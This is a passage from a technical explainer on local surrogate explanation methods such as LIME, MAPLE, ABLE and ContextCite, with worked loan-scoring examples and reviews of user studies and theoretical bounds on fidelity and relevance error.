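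Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's weights converge as it draws more samples, which reduces the sampling noise, but the number of samples their guarantee requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with e^(10/ν²). At the default width ν, the second factor alone is e^160. In practice LIME needs far fewer samples, and Mardaoui and Garreau's predictions matched 100 runs of 5,000 samples each quite well.

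Many of LIME's samples are also close to useless. In the three-word example, a third of them are empty reviews with a weight of 0.0003. GLIME, a variant from 2023, builds the weights into the sampling, so it rarely draws distant inputs instead of drawing them often and discounting them. DLIME removes the randomness by choosing real training cases with a fixed clustering procedure.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a stripped-down version that they call C-LIME. It has no bins, no kernel and no limit on the number of features. It adds normally distributed noise to x and fits an ordinary linear regression to the results. With unlimited samples, the weight on feature i is

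cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of x and σ² is here the variance of the noise. They prove that this equals the average slope of f around x, which is what SmoothGrad, a method that averages the model's gradients, computes directly. For the applicant in the product model, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5, the same as in the best linear surrogate of the previous section.

This also limits how much C-LIME's explanations can differ between neighbouring inputs. If the slope of f never exceeds M, the explanations of two inputs differ by at most M/(2σ) times the distance between them. This bound grows as the noise gets smaller, so a more local explanation may change faster from one applicant to the next. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, though, C-LIME converged with fewer samples when the noise was smaller, and it needed far fewer samples than their theory requires.

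### Newer variants

A linear surrogate cannot follow a curved function, so some researchers have replaced it. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces HF-LIME, which fits a sum of hinge functions. Each hinge is zero up to some value of a feature and rises in a straight line after it, and HF-LIME can multiply hinges to represent interactions between features. It also changes how points are sampled, picking a random direction from x and then a random distance, with the kernel determining how likely each distance is.

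The tests covered five datasets, three kinds of black-box model and six kernel widths. HF-LIME's root-mean-square error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. It was 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method with the same sampling and a linear surrogate. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so better sampling accounts for much of the improvement. On a credit dataset, with a random forest and the default width, the errors were 0.320 for LIME, 0.145 for LEMON and 0.090 for HF-LIME.

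The paper describes HF-LIME as best throughout, but LEMON had the lower error in two of the reported settings, both with neural networks. The test inputs also came from the kind of sampling that HF-LIME and LEMON use for fitting, which probably put LIME at a disadvantage. The lower error also comes with a less readable surrogate. A surrogate made of four products of hinges can reproduce the product model exactly, but it would be much harder to read than x1·x2.

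In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) kept a linear surrogate but moved the samples to the boundary between two decisions. They argue that when x is far from the boundary, nearly all its neighbours get the same decision, so many different linear models fit them equally well. ABLE starts from noisy copies of x. It changes each copy just enough to flip the model's decision, using existing methods for fooling classifiers, and then changes the result just enough to flip the decision back. Each copy yields a pair of inputs on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to all the pairs.

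The nearest point at which the lender would approve the refused applicant is about (0.58, 0.86). ABLE would describe the boundary around that point, where the ratio of the weights of x1 and x2 is about 1.5 to 1. At her actual position, the ratio is 1.6 to 1. The difference is small here, but it could be large for an applicant further from approval, and ABLE's surrogate would then be of little use for predicting how small changes affect that applicant's score.

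Khadka and colleagues compared ABLE with LIME and three of its variants, including GLIME, on 18 neural networks trained on six datasets. ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 cases and the best stability in 12, with ties in four. They tried four versions of ABLE, each with a different way of flipping the decision. If these counts use the best result from the four versions, ABLE had more chances to win than its rivals.

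### MAPLE, step by step

MAPLE learns from the data which cases are similar to x, so it doesn't need random deletions. To explain a black-box model f, it trains a random forest to predict f's outputs for the training cases. Each tree assigns every case to a leaf, a final group whose cases all get the same prediction from that tree. Cases that share a leaf with x in many trees count as close to it.

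Let there be K trees (K is no longer LIME's limit on features), and let numₖ(x) be the number of training cases in the leaf where tree k puts x. The weight of training case xᵢ is

w(xᵢ, x) = (1/K) Σₖ cₖ(xᵢ, x) / numₖ(x)

where cₖ is 1 if tree k puts xᵢ and x in the same leaf, and 0 otherwise. Each tree therefore has one vote, which it divides equally among the cases in x's leaf, and the weights add up to 1.

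The forest also ranks the features. The question at the root of a tree is the one that best separates high outputs from low ones, and MAPLE scores each feature by how much the root questions about it reduce the variance of the outputs:

sⱼ = Σₖ rₖ, over the trees whose root question is about feature j

Here rₖ is the reduction in tree k. MAPLE keeps the d features with the highest scores, choosing the d that predicts best on held-out data. It then fits a weighted linear regression to the training cases:

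β = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

Z holds the selected features of each training case and a constant, W holds the weights, and y holds the outputs of f. The coefficients β are the explanation, and MAPLE's prediction is the value of this regression at x.

A forest of three trees is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the lender has scored five earlier applicants with the product model, and the refused applicant is again at (0.5, 0.8).

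| Earlier applicant | x1 | x2 | Score | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| E | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tree 1 splits on whether x2 is above 0.7 and then on whether it is above 0.85, which puts the applicant in a leaf with A and B. Tree 2 splits only on whether x1 is positive and puts her with everyone except E. Tree 3 splits on whether x1 is above 0.45 and then on whether x2 is above 0.85, and puts her with B and C. B shares a leaf with her in all three trees and gets the largest weight.

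Two of the root questions are about x1, and they reduce the variance of the scores by 0.064 and 0.040, so x1 scores 0.104. The root question about x2 reduces it by 0.044. If MAPLE keeps both features, the weighted regression is

g = 0.83·x1 + 0.52·x2 − 0.43

MAPLE's surrogate predicts 0.40 for the applicant, and its weights are close to the 0.8 and 0.5 of the best linear surrogate. If MAPLE kept only x1, the weight on x1 would rise to 1.00 and the prediction would fall to 0.37. These applicants tend to have a higher x2 when x1 is higher, so the weight on x1 would include part of x2's effect.

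Once its forest is trained, MAPLE's calculation involves no randomness, so repeating a request gives the same explanation. Retraining the forest could change that explanation. MAPLE also needs a set of representative cases, while someone without a dataset could run LIME on a text classifier through its public interface.

### MAPLE's results against LIME's

MAPLE can also replace the black-box model. If the lender trains the forest on real outcomes instead of f's outputs, the weighted regression becomes the lender's own model, and each prediction comes with its explanation. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* compared MAPLE with ordinary random forests over 50 trials on each of eight datasets. MAPLE was at least as accurate on every dataset except the music one. On housing prices, the root-mean-square error was 0.419 for MAPLE and 0.486 for the forest.

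MAPLE's own regressions described its behaviour near x better than LIME did. On the housing data, the explanation error was 0.070 for MAPLE's regression and 0.238 for LIME's surrogate of MAPLE. MAPLE's error is not zero because the weights change as x moves, so MAPLE uses a slightly different regression at each neighbouring point.

In the more demanding test, described in the previous section, both methods explained a support vector regression. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for all eight datasets with noise of 0.1, averaged over 25 trials.

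| Dataset | Features | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 8 | 0.282 | 0.150 |
| Happiness | 8 | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Housing | 12 | 0.366 | 0.206 |
| Winequality-red | 12 | 0.295 | 0.204 |
| Day | 15 | 0.242 | 0.170 |
| Music | 70 | 0.326 | 0.304 |
| Communities | 103 | 0.338 | 0.323 |
| Crimes | 103 | 0.183 | 0.232 |

MAPLE has a large advantage on the datasets with few features and almost none on those with many. LIME's lead on Crimes is not significant.

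With noise of 0.25, LIME did better on the three of these datasets with the most features, but MAPLE was significantly better on Autompgs, Happiness, Housing and Winequality-red. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* argues that 0.25 is too large for a local test when there are many features. The same noise per feature moves an input farther when there are more features. Noise of 0.1 in each of 12 features moves an input by a distance of about 0.35, while noise of 0.25 in each of 103 features moves it by about 2.5.

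The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the comparison at 0.1. If LIME ran with its wide default kernel, it was fitting a larger region than the one the test used, and part of MAPLE's lead may come from that mismatch. Neither method is better at every scale, so a lender choosing between them should first decide how large a change in an applicant's record the explanation has to cover.

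MAPLE's regressions can also be long. When trained directly on the Communities data, MAPLE kept an average of 54 of the 103 features. An applicant who received 54 weights would have trouble finding the reason for her refusal among them.

### Detecting a step in the model

Suppose the lender's model adds 0.3 to the score of anyone whose oldest account is at least 24 months old, and otherwise ignores the account's age. An applicant's oldest account is 26 months old. Three months ago, when the account was 23 months old, her score would have been 0.3 lower, so the account's age affects her score.

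MAPLE's regression would give the account's age a weight of zero. Nearly every tree splits close to 24 months, because the scores jump there, so the training cases that share a leaf with the applicant are all on her side of the jump. Among those cases, the account's age makes no difference to the score. LIME makes a different mistake by fitting a sloping line through altered inputs on both sides of the jump, which suggests that every extra month helps a little.

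The lender can detect MAPLE's mistake, however, by checking which training cases received weight. If a feature's effect is smooth, these cases lie on both sides of x. Here their accounts might range from 24 to 60 months, with the applicant near the bottom of the range. This lopsided distribution suggests a step nearby.

The lender can confirm this by gradually raising the account's age and recalculating the weights each time. The weighted cases shift gradually with the age if its effect is smooth. If the effect is a step, they stay in roughly the same range until the age passes 24 months, then jump to a new range.

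*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* tried this on artificial data with 200 cases and five features, only the first of which affected the outcome. The researchers trained a random forest on the data, explained it with MAPLE, and recorded the 20 most heavily weighted training cases at each value of the first feature. When the outcome was a linear function of that feature, these cases were roughly centred on x. When it was a step function, they formed separate groups that met at the steps. When it was a smooth curve with one steep section, they were spread widely over the flat parts and bunched together on the steep part.

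For features with no effect, the weighted cases were instead spread out like the whole dataset. The weighted training cases can therefore help to show why a feature has a weight of zero. If their values cover the feature's whole range, f probably ignores the feature, but if they stop abruptly just short of x on one side, f probably has a step there. A one-sided cutoff doesn't suggest a step when x is near the edge of the data, because there are no cases further out.

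## What makes a class of models interpretable

LIME and MAPLE both return a weighted sum because researchers generally regard weighted sums as easy to understand. The surrogate definition relies on such judgements because it requires g to belong to the interpretable class G but does not specify which models belong there. If G included every neural network, the lender could give the applicant f itself as a surrogate with no fidelity error, and she would be no closer to understanding why she was refused.

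### Simulatability

*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* calls a function interpretable if it is "human simulatable", meaning that a person can do every calculation in reasonable time and describe what each one means. The first condition comes from Lipton. The paper adds the second, which excludes features that nobody can interpret. Lipton treats that condition as a separate property called decomposability.

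The applicant's linear surrogate, 0.8·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.4, is easy to simulate if she knows what x1 and x2 measure. But the model it explains, x1·x2, is also easy to simulate because it takes only one multiplication, so simulatability gives no reason to prefer the surrogate.

Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, points to a different advantage of linear models. The same change in a feature always changes the output by the same amount, which the reader can work out from the feature's weight. Raising x1 by 0.1 adds 0.08 in the surrogate whatever x2 is, but adds a tenth of x2 in the product model, so the reader has to keep both features in mind. Räz draws on philosophers who hold that people understand something to the extent that they can anticipate its behaviour without calculating. Someone could step through every calculation in a model and still be unable to anticipate its behaviour in this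 way.

Simulatability is harder to judge for larger models. A linear model with 100 features needs about 200 additions and multiplications, or some 17 minutes of work at five seconds each. That may be a reasonable time, but nobody could hold the whole model in mind. Lipton concludes that linear models, decision trees and rule lists are not intrinsically interpretable, and that large ones may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Räz agrees that understanding gets harder as features are added, but thinks this is true of every kind of model and that understanding comes in degrees. Understanding also depends on the question. An applicant who wants to know how paying off a debt would change the model's output needs only one of the 100 weights, but she needs all of them to see how the model computed 0.4.

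A decision tree that asks 20 questions in a row can have over a million leaves, yet scoring one applicant takes only 20 answers. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. An auditor could not read the whole tree, although an applicant could follow her own path through it. She would still learn little about what would happen if her first answer changed, because she would then face up to 19 questions she had never seen.

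A short rule can also be meaningless. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose component 7 is above 0.3 and component 12 is below −0.2, where the components are mixtures of features from inside a neural network. This rule takes seconds to apply, but it fails the test because nobody could say what it means. Familiar features can also mislead. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age and immunodeficiency.

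The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* objects that simulatability excludes any model that outperforms people. If someone could step through a strong game-playing program in reasonable time, they could play as well as the program. The post suggests a looser test, in which a person studies the algorithm for a few hours and then works through it on paper, without a time limit or access to the original. The objection is weaker for local surrogates, because only the surrogate g has to be simple, and a simple g may fit a complicated model f in a small enough neighbourhood.

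### Complexity budgets

Researchers often replace "reasonable time" with a limit on the number of features, such as LIME's K. Ribeiro and colleagues used limits of six and ten words in their experiments with people. They note that the right form of explanation depends on the audience. Machine-learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network, a diagram of how variables depend on each other, while others may prefer a few weighted features.

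MAPLE has no such limit, even though the paper that introduced it defines interpretability by simulatability. On average, it kept about 6 of 70 features on the Music data and 20 of 103 on Crimes. On Communities it kept 54 of 103, or 50 with a different kind of tree ensemble. A weighted sum of 54 features is hard to call simulatable, so MAPLE may not meet the paper's definition of a local explanation on Communities.

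A tighter limit on complexity usually makes the surrogate less faithful. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME's variants, lists both compactness and completeness among the qualities of a good explanation, although improving one often makes the other worse. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful as its class of models allows, and persuasive if it gives up some faithfulness to suit the reader. On this view, limiting complexity is a way to make an explanation more persuasive.

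Herman suggests separating the task of matching f from the task of simplifying the explanation for the reader. A researcher might first grow a tree with 40 levels to match f as closely as possible, and then cut it to 10 levels for the reader. Comparing the two trees would show how much accuracy the shorter one loses. The lender could likewise report the fidelity error of our applicant's surrogate with and without x2.

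### Interpretable representations

When f uses features that nobody can interpret, the surrogate can use interpretable ones instead. A text classifier may convert each word into a long list of numbers, but LIME's surrogate depends only on which words are present.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, object that a surrogate of this kind does not always approximate f. We can compare two functions only by giving them the same inputs. If f takes continuous numbers and g takes ones and zeros, their domains differ, so Han and colleagues do not count fitting g to f as true function approximation.

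The mismatch affects what the weights mean. Suppose the lender's model were f = 0.8·x1 + 0.5·x2, and a method explained it by setting features to zero. At (0.5, 0.8), setting either feature to zero lowers the score by 0.40 (0.8 × 0.5 for x1 and 0.5 × 0.8 for x2). The surrogate therefore gives both features a weight of 0.40, although raising x1 by 0.1 would add 0.08 to the score and raising x2 by 0.1 would add only 0.05. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when they explained 100 life expectancy predictions from a linear regression. LIME recovered the regression's weights multiplied by the inputs, not the weights themselves.

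One reply is that g should approximate f(h(z′)) rather than f, where h turns a list of ones and zeros, z′, into an input, for example by deleting words from a review. This function takes the same lists as g, so g can approximate it in the ordinary sense. But in the review example, even a perfect g would show only how f responds to deletions. The reply is less convincing for numbers that LIME has sorted into bins. LIME picks a random value from the bin, so a list does not correspond to any one input, and g can at best approximate an average of f's outputs.

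### Surrogates for a language model's context

Language models often answer questions using documents supplied with the question, known as the context. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use a surrogate to find which parts of the context led to a particular answer. They usually divide the context into sentences and represent each altered context by a list v, with a 1 for every sentence kept and a 0 for every sentence deleted. The function they approximate is

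f(v) = the probability that the model gives its original answer using only the sentences marked 1

Both f and g take lists of ones and zeros, so the shared-domain objection does not apply.

ContextCite draws lists at random and queries the model to find the probability p of the original answer for each. It converts p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a weighted sum can fall outside the range 0 to 1. It then fits a sparse linear surrogate with the lasso, and each sentence's weight is its score. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and ContextCite needed only 32 altered contexts. So few are enough because usually only a handful of sentences matter. In this example, two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of deleting both was roughly the sum of the effects of deleting each alone.

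A high weight means that a sentence influenced the answer, not that it supports the answer. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence should still get a high weight, whereas a method that looks for supporting text might find nothing.

A linear surrogate does less well when sentences repeat each other. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds of the answer are 2 if either is present and −2 if both are missing. If all four combinations are equally likely, the best linear surrogate gives each sentence a weight of 2. It predicts that deleting one sentence when both are present would lower the log-odds by 2, but the log-odds would not change.

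ContextCite is also less local than LIME. It samples every combination of sentences with equal probability, so a typical altered context is missing about half its sentences, and it does not give more weight to contexts closer to the original. The surrogate can therefore be accurate on average and still be wrong about the effect of deleting a single sentence.

### Using LIME to find a model's faults

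Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could use LIME to choose between two classifiers that separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. They trained the first on the original messages and the second on the same messages after removing many words that would not be useful elsewhere. The second classifier was more accurate on new web pages about religion, at 69.0% against 57.3%. But the first was more accurate on held-out messages, at 94.0% against 88.6%, so anyone relying on this usual test would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

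Each version of the experiment used 100 online workers with a basic knowledge of religion. They compared the two classifiers' explanations for at most six messages, with at most six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Participants were good at this in every version, but they did better with LIME than with the method that deletes one word at a time, and much better when submodular pick was used to select the messages. They all saw explanations alongside the messages, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done with the messages alone.

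In another experiment, workers tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words for removal. Each saw ten messages with ten-word explanations. The first 10 people's choices produced 10 new classifiers. Five more people then worked on each of these, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which gave 250 final classifiers. Each person spent 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds behind each final classifier took just under 11 minutes. The final classifiers did much better on the web pages. With submodular pick, people removed an average of 200 words, 174 of which were each chosen by at least half of them.

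Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with the important patches highlighted. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, but a second look alone would probably not explain such a large change.

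None of these tasks required arithmetic. People succeeded because they knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion and that snow doesn't determine whether an animal is a dog or a wolf. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the features in an explanation need to be meaningful, but they provide little evidence about whether people need to be able to calculate g.

### Predicting what the model will do

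Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead call a model simulatable if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. A surrogate whose output people can easily calculate may still not make f simulatable in this sense.

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They used neural networks trained on film reviews and on census records, with the census data used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students saw 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the model's output for an altered version of an input, before and after seeing an explanation of its output for the original. Hase and Bansal chose cases so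 that students could not succeed by guessing the right answer to the underlying question.

They compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation, including Anchors, which gives if-then rules, and a combination of all the methods. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with both tests combined.

| Explanation | Census records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.25 | +0.99 |
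| Anchors | +5.01 | +1.71 |
| Similar cases (prototypes) | +1.68 | +3.68 |
| Steps to a different decision | +5.27 | −1.93 |
| All combined | +0.33 | +3.80 |

Only LIME's result on the census records was statistically significant, with a margin of error of 8.83 points. With ten comparisons, though, at least one result this strong would turn up about 13% of the time even if none of the explanations worked. Hase and Bansal warn that their margins are wide, so the other methods may also help.

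One film review shows how LIME can fail. The classifier rated the review positive, and LIME gave each of five words a weight smaller than 0.04, with a baseline of 0.91. Changing "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid" switched the classifier's output to negative. According to LIME's surrogate, removing those three words could lower the output by at most 0.12. The surrogate also had no weights for the new words, because its interpretable representation covered only the words in the original review.

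The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model gave its output. Higher ratings did not predict more correct answers. On the census records, rating an explanation 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but barely improved accuracy. Researchers who only ask people whether they like an explanation may therefore learn little about whether it works. Herman worries that such tests may even favor explanations that agree with a user's mistaken beliefs about the model.

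### Simulated readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the participants with algorithms. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained an algorithm to do a version of the forward test. After 16 training examples, it was right 94.2% of the time with LIME and 82.3% without explanations. The students' accuracy on the census records had been about 82% with LIME and 71% without.

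The comparison is unfair because the algorithm saw an explanation of the case it had to predict. Hase and Bansal avoided this in their forward test because LIME's explanation can give away the output. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people use only part of the information in an explanation.

More recent work often uses language models as readers. *ConSim* (2025) does this for concept-based explanations and describes the results as an approximation that cannot replace human studies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model, with the same architecture as the original, to predict the original's outputs from the input and the features that an explanation ranks highest. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations. A capable language model may work out the answer from the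 input alone, and we would then learn nothing about the explanation from its success.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people, but with explanations that the model writes itself. Much of the direct evidence on how people use surrogates still comes from studies from 2016 to 2020. *Which LIME should I trust?* urges researchers to run user studies more consistently and scientifically.

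### Does a lower fidelity error make explanations more useful?

The most direct evidence that it does comes from the house-price experiment by Plumb and colleagues, in which people needed fewer changes to reach a target price when the network was easier to approximate. Their training method, ExpO, adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

average over training cases of [prediction error + γ · R(x)]

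To calculate R(x), ExpO draws inputs around the training case x, runs the network on them and fits a linear function to the outputs. R(x) is the average squared error of this fit. A larger γ makes the network closer to linear around each case but may reduce its accuracy. Plumb and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in training, which would give the product model a penalty of 0.5² × 0.5² = 0.0625 at every input. ExpO would therefore discourage a network from learning this interaction unless the interaction improved predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

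On seven regression datasets, ExpO reduced the fidelity error by at least about 25%, and often by more than half, with similar or slightly better accuracy. A version that needs less computation varies only one randomly chosen feature at a time. For one house, it reduced the error of LIME's explanation from 1.15 to 0.02 and the number of non-zero weights after rounding from 11 to 7.

In the experiment with people, each participant saw an ordinary network and one trained with ExpO side by side, starting from the same house. The explanations gave the size of each feature's expected effect but replaced its name with a label such as "Item 7", so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about houses. The explanations therefore didn't meet the requirement that people can say what each calculation means, but participants could still use them to change the predicted price. Meaningful features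 may matter less for changing a prediction than for judging whether it is reasonable.

The participants' advantage with the ExpO network was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Twenty-six participants said the ExpO network's explanations better matched how the price changed, 11 chose the ordinary network's, and 15 or more had no preference. The ExpO network was also easier to steer for a simple algorithm that relied only on the explanations.

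The experiment, however, compared two networks, not two explanations of the same network. A network that is closer to linear may be easier to steer for that reason alone, because a change that worked once is likely to work again. To isolate the effect of fidelity error, researchers would have to keep f fixed and vary only the surrogate. A lender explaining a past refusal also has to keep f fixed, because retraining its model would not explain that decision.

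Some participants also did well because the explanations were inaccurate. Most of those who preferred the ordinary network said it let them reach the target quickly. Plumb and colleagues think they benefited from unpredictable jumps in the price, which sometimes landed in the target range. A lower step count therefore does not always indicate a more faithful explanation.

An explanation can also be useful when it has no surrogate whose fidelity could be measured. In the experiment with the two religion classifiers, people did well with the method that deletes one word at a time and produces a list of words, because they just had to notice that a classifier was relying on the wrong ones. Similarly, a loan applicant who suspects that the lender used the wrong person's records may need only the names of the features, although she would need accurate weights to know how much a change would raise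 her score.

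## What a close approximation does and does not show

The applicant's surrogate, 0.8·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.4, has a fidelity error of only 0.0001 in the neighbourhood formed by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of her features. Someone with features of −0.8 and −0.5 also scores 0.4 in the product model, but the surrogate gives this person −1.29, which is lower than any score the product model can produce.

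### How the neighbourhood changes the weights

The best single linear surrogate for the lender's whole population is the constant 0. A higher x1 raises the score of everyone with a positive x2 and lowers the score of everyone with a negative x2, so x1 has no effect on average, and neither does x2. The constant's fidelity error is the average of x1² · x2², which is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

The applicant's surrogate is much less accurate over the whole population. It differs from the model by (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.8), and its mean squared error is 0.568, about five times that of a surrogate that uses neither feature.

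The lender could also make a reasonable choice between these extremes, such as comparing the applicant with everyone whose features are both positive. When the features are independent, the best weight on x1 is the average of x2 in the neighbourhood, the best weight on x2 is the average of x1, and the error is the product of the two variances.

| Neighbourhood | Best linear surrogate | Its fidelity error | Error of the applicant's surrogate |
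|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.1 around the applicant | 0.8·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Everyone with two positive features | 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.25 | 0.0069 | 0.0144 |
| The whole population | 0 | 0.1111 | 0.5678 |

The surrogate for people with two positive features also returns exactly 0.4 for the applicant, but it gives x1 and x2 equal weights. The surrogate fitted close to her gives x1 1.6 times the weight of x2. If she wants to know which feature to improve, and can only improve it a little, she should use the one fitted close to her. But if the lender sends her only the weights, she can't tell which surrogate they came from.

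The weights can also stay the same while the approximation gets worse. With noise of 0.5 around the applicant, the best weights are still 0.8 and 0.5, but the fidelity error is 0.0625.

### Eight methods as local approximations

Some explanation methods approximate f, some borrow from game theory, and some measure the slope of f with respect to each feature. These methods often disagree about the same prediction, and Han and colleagues note that practitioners tend to choose between them by personal preference. Han and colleagues also show that eight popular methods all fit a linear function to f near x and differ only in the neighbourhood and loss they use.

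In Han and colleagues' framework, a method alters the input x by adding random noise to it or multiplying it by random noise. The explanation is the g in G with the lowest average loss over these altered inputs. The loss must be zero only when g matches f on every altered input, a condition that squared error meets. Han and colleagues also use a gradient-matching loss, which compares the slopes of f and g instead of their outputs.

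| Method | Altered inputs | What g must match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus normal noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x plus normal noise | Slopes |
| Vanilla Gradients | x plus normal noise that shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | x times a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | x times a random number just below 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | x with random features set to zero, weighted by an exponential kernel | Outputs |
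| KernelSHAP | x with random features set to zero, weighted by a kernel from game theory | Outputs |
| Occlusion | x combined with a list that marks one random feature | Outputs |

For SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the proof shows that the weights that minimise the gradient-matching loss are the ones the method returns. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the proof consists mostly of turning the kernel into a probability distribution over altered inputs. The version of LIME in the table multiplies x by ones and zeros, so f and g take the same inputs and the shared-domain objection doesn't apply.

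The product model shows why the methods disagree. C-LIME, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients all give the applicant weights of 0.8 and 0.5. Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the value of its feature and gives 0.4 and 0.4. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.8) before multiplying, which gives 0.2 and 0.2. All three answers are calculated correctly, but an applicant who read 0.2 and 0.2 as the effects of small changes would wrongly conclude that x1 and x2 were equally worth improving.

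Matching slopes also does not determine the surrogate's constant. Han and colleagues suggest setting it to f(0), the model's output when every feature is zero. This recovers f exactly if f is linear. But in the product model f(0) is 0, and the surrogate, 0.8·x1 + 0.5·x2, gives the applicant a score of 0.8, which means approval. The constant would have to be −0.4 to reproduce her actual score.

Han and colleagues list several methods that do not fit the framework, including Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, and DeepLIFT, which traces contributions back through a network. One can also choose both the noise and the loss to suit a method, and the proof for Occlusion depends on choosing a suitable loss. Fitting the framework is therefore weak evidence that a method gives people a surrogate they can use. The framework does, however, identify the neighbourhood to which each method's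 numbers apply.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the interpretable class contains a perfect copy of f. They first measure how far f is from the class:

d(f, G) = the lowest worst-case loss that any g in G can achieve over all inputs

Suppose an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε everywhere in its own neighbourhood. By the theorem, however small ε is, there is another neighbourhood in which the loss of g* reaches at least d(f, G).

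The definition of d(f, G) implies that every member of G, including g*, has a loss of at least d(f, G) on some input. The proof takes such an input for g* and constructs a neighbourhood that includes it.

With squared error, d(f, G) is 1 for the product model and linear surrogates. The model returns 1 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the square, and −1 at the other two. A linear function's values at opposite corners add up to the same total on both diagonals, so it must be off by at least 1 at some corner. The constant 0 is off by exactly 1 at all four. The applicant's surrogate is furthest off at (−1, −1), where it returns −1.7 and the model returns 1.

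The theorem's bad neighbourhood could be anywhere, so the theorem is no reason to doubt the surrogate near the applicant. It does rule out a best explanation for all purposes, except when f belongs to G, because then d(f, G) is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation until someone specifies a neighbourhood, and that the best explanation is then the g that minimises the loss there. But the theorem doesn't help anyone choose the neighbourhood.

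### Relevance error

A surrogate can also be accurate on average but wrong about the cases that a reader would compare. The applicant's surrogate gives 0.4 to both her and someone with features of 1 and 0, so a reader would expect the model to treat them alike, but the model gives the other person a score of 0.

Mistakes of this kind make up the relevance error, which Koriche and colleagues would ideally minimise. In symbols, it is

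R = E[¼(f(z) − f(x))² | g(z) = g(x)]

R is the average loss over the inputs z that match x, meaning g(z) = g(x). The model's outputs run from −1 to 1, with yes-or-no decisions coded as 1 and −1. Two different decisions have a loss of ¼ × 2² = 1 and two identical ones have a loss of 0, so R is the share of matching inputs for which the model decides differently than it does for x.

In this framework, every feature is a yes-or-no statement, such as "income is at least $65,000", coded as 1 or −1. Each feature of an altered input keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). At σ = 1, about 27% of the features change on average, and a larger σ keeps altered inputs closer to the original.

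Because R is hard to calculate, Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error F instead, with the same factor of ¼. Their bound is

R ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · F

The bound applies only if the surrogate has at most k non-zero weights, including the constant, and no point error.

To prove the bound, suppose an altered input z matches x, meaning that g(z) = g(x). Since g has no point error, g(x) = f(x), so the surrogate's error at z is the difference between f(z) and f(x). F averages the squared errors over all altered inputs, and squared errors are never negative, so F is at least R times the probability of a match. An altered input always matches if it keeps the values of all the features that g uses. This happens with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k, which gives the bound.

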